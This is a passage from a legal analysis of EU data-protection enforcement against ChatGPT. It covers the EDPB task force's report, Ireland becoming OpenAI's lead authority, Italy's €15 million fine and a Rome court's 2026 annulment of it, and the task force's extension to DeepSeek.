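The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wanted action against ChatGPT on consumer protection grounds. *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), which BEUC published on the day of the Italian order, called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. BEUC was responding to a complaint that an American campaign group had filed with the US Federal Trade Commission, and it feared that consumers would go unprotected in the years before the AI Act took effect. In April, RTÉ reported, BEUC wrote to the European networks of consumer safety and consumer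 protection authorities. It asked them to investigate urgently whether chatbots could mislead people with false but convincing content, a danger it thought greater for children and younger consumers. Those networks deal with consumer law, so a task force coordinating GDPR cases could have met only part of BEUC's demand.

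## Did the task force produce consistent enforcement?

The task force mostly did not produce consistent enforcement. The authorities agreed on some preliminary views about ChatGPT and on a common list of questions for OpenAI. Only the Garante went on to issue a final decision about the service's launch, so no final decisions conflicted. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's decision because the case should have passed to Ireland.

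### The report of May 2024

The EDPB published the task force's report on 24 May 2024, while the national investigations were still open. The Board called the report's views preliminary and said they did not prejudge any authority's own analysis, according to a summary reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The participants offered their findings as a "common denominator", according to The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. The cookie banner task force had used the same phrase.

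The highest-stakes question was whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on personal data collected from the web. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, so it had to show that it needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh its interest. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* explains that this balancing includes what people could reasonably expect.

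The participants set out this test without deciding whether OpenAI passed it, leaving open the same legal question that the Garante had left open thirteen months earlier. They did offer useful advice. According to William Fry, they thought safeguards could tip the balance in a company's favour. A company could define precisely what it collects, leave out certain kinds of data, avoid sources such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data. The participants accepted that nobody can examine so large a dataset item by item, but they expected OpenAI to prove that its safeguards worked.

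The task force was firmer on fairness. It said OpenAI may not pass its responsibility for complying with the GDPR to its users, for instance through a clause making them responsible for what they type.

The task force's views on transparency depended on where the data came from. A company that collects data from the web may be exempt from informing each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. But if OpenAI trains on what users type or upload, it must tell them so "clearly and demonstrably", according to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*.

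The authorities came closest to a joint finding against OpenAI on accuracy. ChatGPT generates probable text, which can be biased or invented, and users may take it for fact, so OpenAI has to warn them. The authorities concluded that its warnings were helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". They also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reported.

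The participants noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasing their data because correcting it was technically difficult. They wanted the company to keep improving how people could exercise their rights. The Garante had let OpenAI restore the service in April 2023 with the same problem unsolved.

The report's annex contains the common questionnaire, which Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, describes as five pages of very detailed questions. The questionnaire is the best public evidence of practical cooperation, since authorities had been sending OpenAI overlapping questions in the summer of 2023. But the Board published it three months after Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead authority and took over much of the questioning.

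### How Ireland took the lead

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish company |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally notifies OpenAI of the infringements it alleges |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority informs OpenAI that it recognises the company as its EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine, on condition that OpenAI guarantees the full amount |
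| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the Garante's decision |

These dates come from the Rome court's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). William Fry and others write that OpenAI established the Irish company in February 2024, but they confuse its formation with its recognition. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border processing only on 15 February 2024.

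That raised the question of what should happen to cases that other authorities had already opened. The task force answered part of it in a footnote to its report. According to the legal scholar Theodore Christakis in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the task force said that authorities should transfer pending proceedings to the lead authority if the infringements were of a "continuing or continuous nature", but left open what to do about infringements that had already ended.

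The authorities then handled their cases differently. According to the court, other authorities with cases about the same conduct declined competence and sent Ireland everything they had gathered. The Garante split its case, sending Ireland the files on infringements it considered still under way and keeping those on infringements it considered completed before 15 February 2024.

The Board had founded the task force to prevent this kind of disagreement, and the authorities had time to deal with it. Almost nine months passed between Ireland's recognition of the establishment and the Italian fine. Any authority could have asked the Board for an opinion on completed infringements, but there is no public sign that one did.

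### Italy's fine

The Garante found five infringements by OpenAI, concerning the unreported breach, the legal basis for training, privacy information, age checks and the information campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023. It fined OpenAI and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

Italy's data protection authority announced its 15 million euro fine against OpenAI on 20 December 2024 and said the amount took account of the company's "cooperative attitude", according to AFP's *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros after ChatGPT probe* (2024). OpenAI said it would appeal.

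Inaccurate output was one of the four grounds for the March 2023 order, but it is not among these five infringements. The Garante may have treated it as a continuing infringement and sent it to Ireland. The only fine therefore did not cover inaccurate output, the point on which the task force had come closest to a joint finding.

### The argument over Opinion 8/2019

The GDPR has no express rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment while a case against it is pending. The French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB about this in 2019, and it answered in *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). Under the opinion, if a company creates its main or only EU establishment before an authority has reached a final decision, "every pending proceeding" goes to the authority of that country. The first authority's work remains valid, and the new lead authority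 can use its evidence and then follows the usual procedure for draft decisions. The EDPB required the establishment to be real and lasting, a condition the Garante had cited, to deter companies from shopping for a convenient authority.

The dispute depended on how the Board had described the opinion's scope. The Board wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts for some time, while a continuous one consists of repeated acts of the same kind.

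The Garante read the opinion to mean that a case moved to the new lead authority only if the infringement was continuing or continuous. It argued that OpenAI had completed the infringements in question before Ireland took the lead, so Italy could still punish them. OpenAI read the opinion as covering every case without a final decision, whatever the type of infringement. It added that the Garante's distinction was so uncertain that an authority could choose which cases to keep. Both sides relied on the principle that an act is governed by the rules in force when it takes place. The Garante took the act to be the infringement, while OpenAI took it to be the decision.

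The judge, Damiana Colla, agreed with OpenAI. She pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". The Board had explained that a company's establishment can change during an infringement only if the infringement lasts for some time, so she thought the Board was describing the most common cases without excluding others. The Board had also chosen the final decision as the cut-off because it is easy to identify.

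She also had a practical objection. A court must settle which authority is competent before it examines the merits, but under the Garante's approach the court would first have to examine each infringement to see whether it was over. A single case could then be divided between authorities, as this one had been. She considered the exceptions that let an authority other than the lead act, such as urgency or a purely local case, and found none applied.

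Colla therefore held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have transferred it to Ireland as soon as OpenAI's establishment there was recognised. She ruled only on this point, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, and did not decide whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR or whether the fine was too high. Because the questions were new, each side had to pay its own costs.

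Colla had the better argument on the wording of the opinion, because "every pending proceeding" is hard to reconcile with an exception for completed infringements. The opinion is not binding law, but she treated it as authoritative guidance, which is reasonable when the GDPR has no express rule. Her reasoning also suggests that the Garante lost its case because of timing. If it had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024, the later change of lead authority would not have affected its competence.

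### Could Ireland have punished the same conduct?

The judgment's full reasoning became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. A week later, Christakis and Giulio Monga criticised the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape*. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment, so it is doubtful that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If Ireland cannot act, and every other authority loses its competence once OpenAI has an Irish establishment, no authority can enforce the law against OpenAI for the launch period.

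The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing gives Christakis and Monga some support, because it covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. But the Board wrote in Opinion 8/2019 that transferred proceedings "will continue" under the new lead authority, which makes sense only if that authority can decide them. Christakis and Monga also complain that the court discarded the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it. That criticism is too harsh, since Colla gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, although she did not classify the individual infringements. They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the wider question, and an Irish decision on the launch period would test it.

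No Data Protection Commission ruling on the files it received from other authorities appears to be public as of early December 2026. Two of its recent publications show that it is active on AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, with sections on legal basis, transparency and children. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, says that in recent weeks the authority had been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

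There also appears to be no public report that the Garante has appealed. In March it said it needed to see the court's reasons before deciding.

### What the task force can take credit for

Christakis summed up the enforcement record in his title, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". He wrote the day after the judgment, before its reasons were available, but his summary is still accurate. Spain, France, Poland and several German states had opened investigations in 2023. Soon after the Italian fine, an official at another authority told Christakis that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon. Fifteen months later, no other authority had published a final decision about the launch period. Christakis thought the move to the one-stop-shop might have absorbed or frozen some of the cases. He also wondered whether a political mood hostile to regulation had influenced the authorities,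 though he offered no direct evidence.

He counters that the authorities changed OpenAI's behaviour without a lasting fine. His first example is the changes OpenAI made in April 2023 to restore its service in Italy. These were improvements, but they resulted from the Garante's order and conditions, which predated the task force. OpenAI told the Garante that European users, not just Italians, could use its form for objection and erasure, so some of the benefit reached other countries without any coordination.

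Christakis writes that the task force's work and the national investigations "undoubtedly contributed" to the pressure that led OpenAI and other companies to establish themselves in Europe, appoint data protection officers and publish European privacy policies. "Undoubtedly" is too strong for OpenAI's Irish company, because OpenAI formed it six days before the Italian order and twenty days before the task force existed. The pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to turn it into a working establishment over the following eleven months, but the public evidence is not enough to separate the task force's influence from that of the national cases or OpenAI's own commercial plans.

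The task force can most clearly be credited with the questionnaire and the preliminary views. Authorities may also have benefited from sharing information in private, but outsiders cannot assess this. But the Board gave its fullest answer on AI training through its formal procedure. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and then asked the Board for an opinion. That December the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which Christakis calls the first Europe-wide framework on the subject. The authorities could have requested such an opinion in April 2023, but the Garante had already decided its case by the time they had one.

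### From ChatGPT to AI in general

On 12 February 2025 the EDPB (2025) announced that it had extended the task force to AI enforcement generally, thirteen months after most of its members had voted to limit it to ChatGPT. The immediate cause was DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Italy had again moved first, restricting the processing of Italian users' data on 30 January. The members made the task force their forum for coordination on DeepSeek, according to the minutes (EDPB, *102nd Plenary meeting*, 2025). They also planned a "quick response team" for urgent matters, which would not limit any authority's power to act. A Board spokesperson said that several authorities had already taken action and more might follow (The Star, *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says*, 2025). Little is publicly known about the task force's work since then, and it does not appear to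 have published another report. In June 2026, Christakis and Monga wrote that a dozen authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel. Like OpenAI when the Board founded the task force, DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU and so no lead authority.
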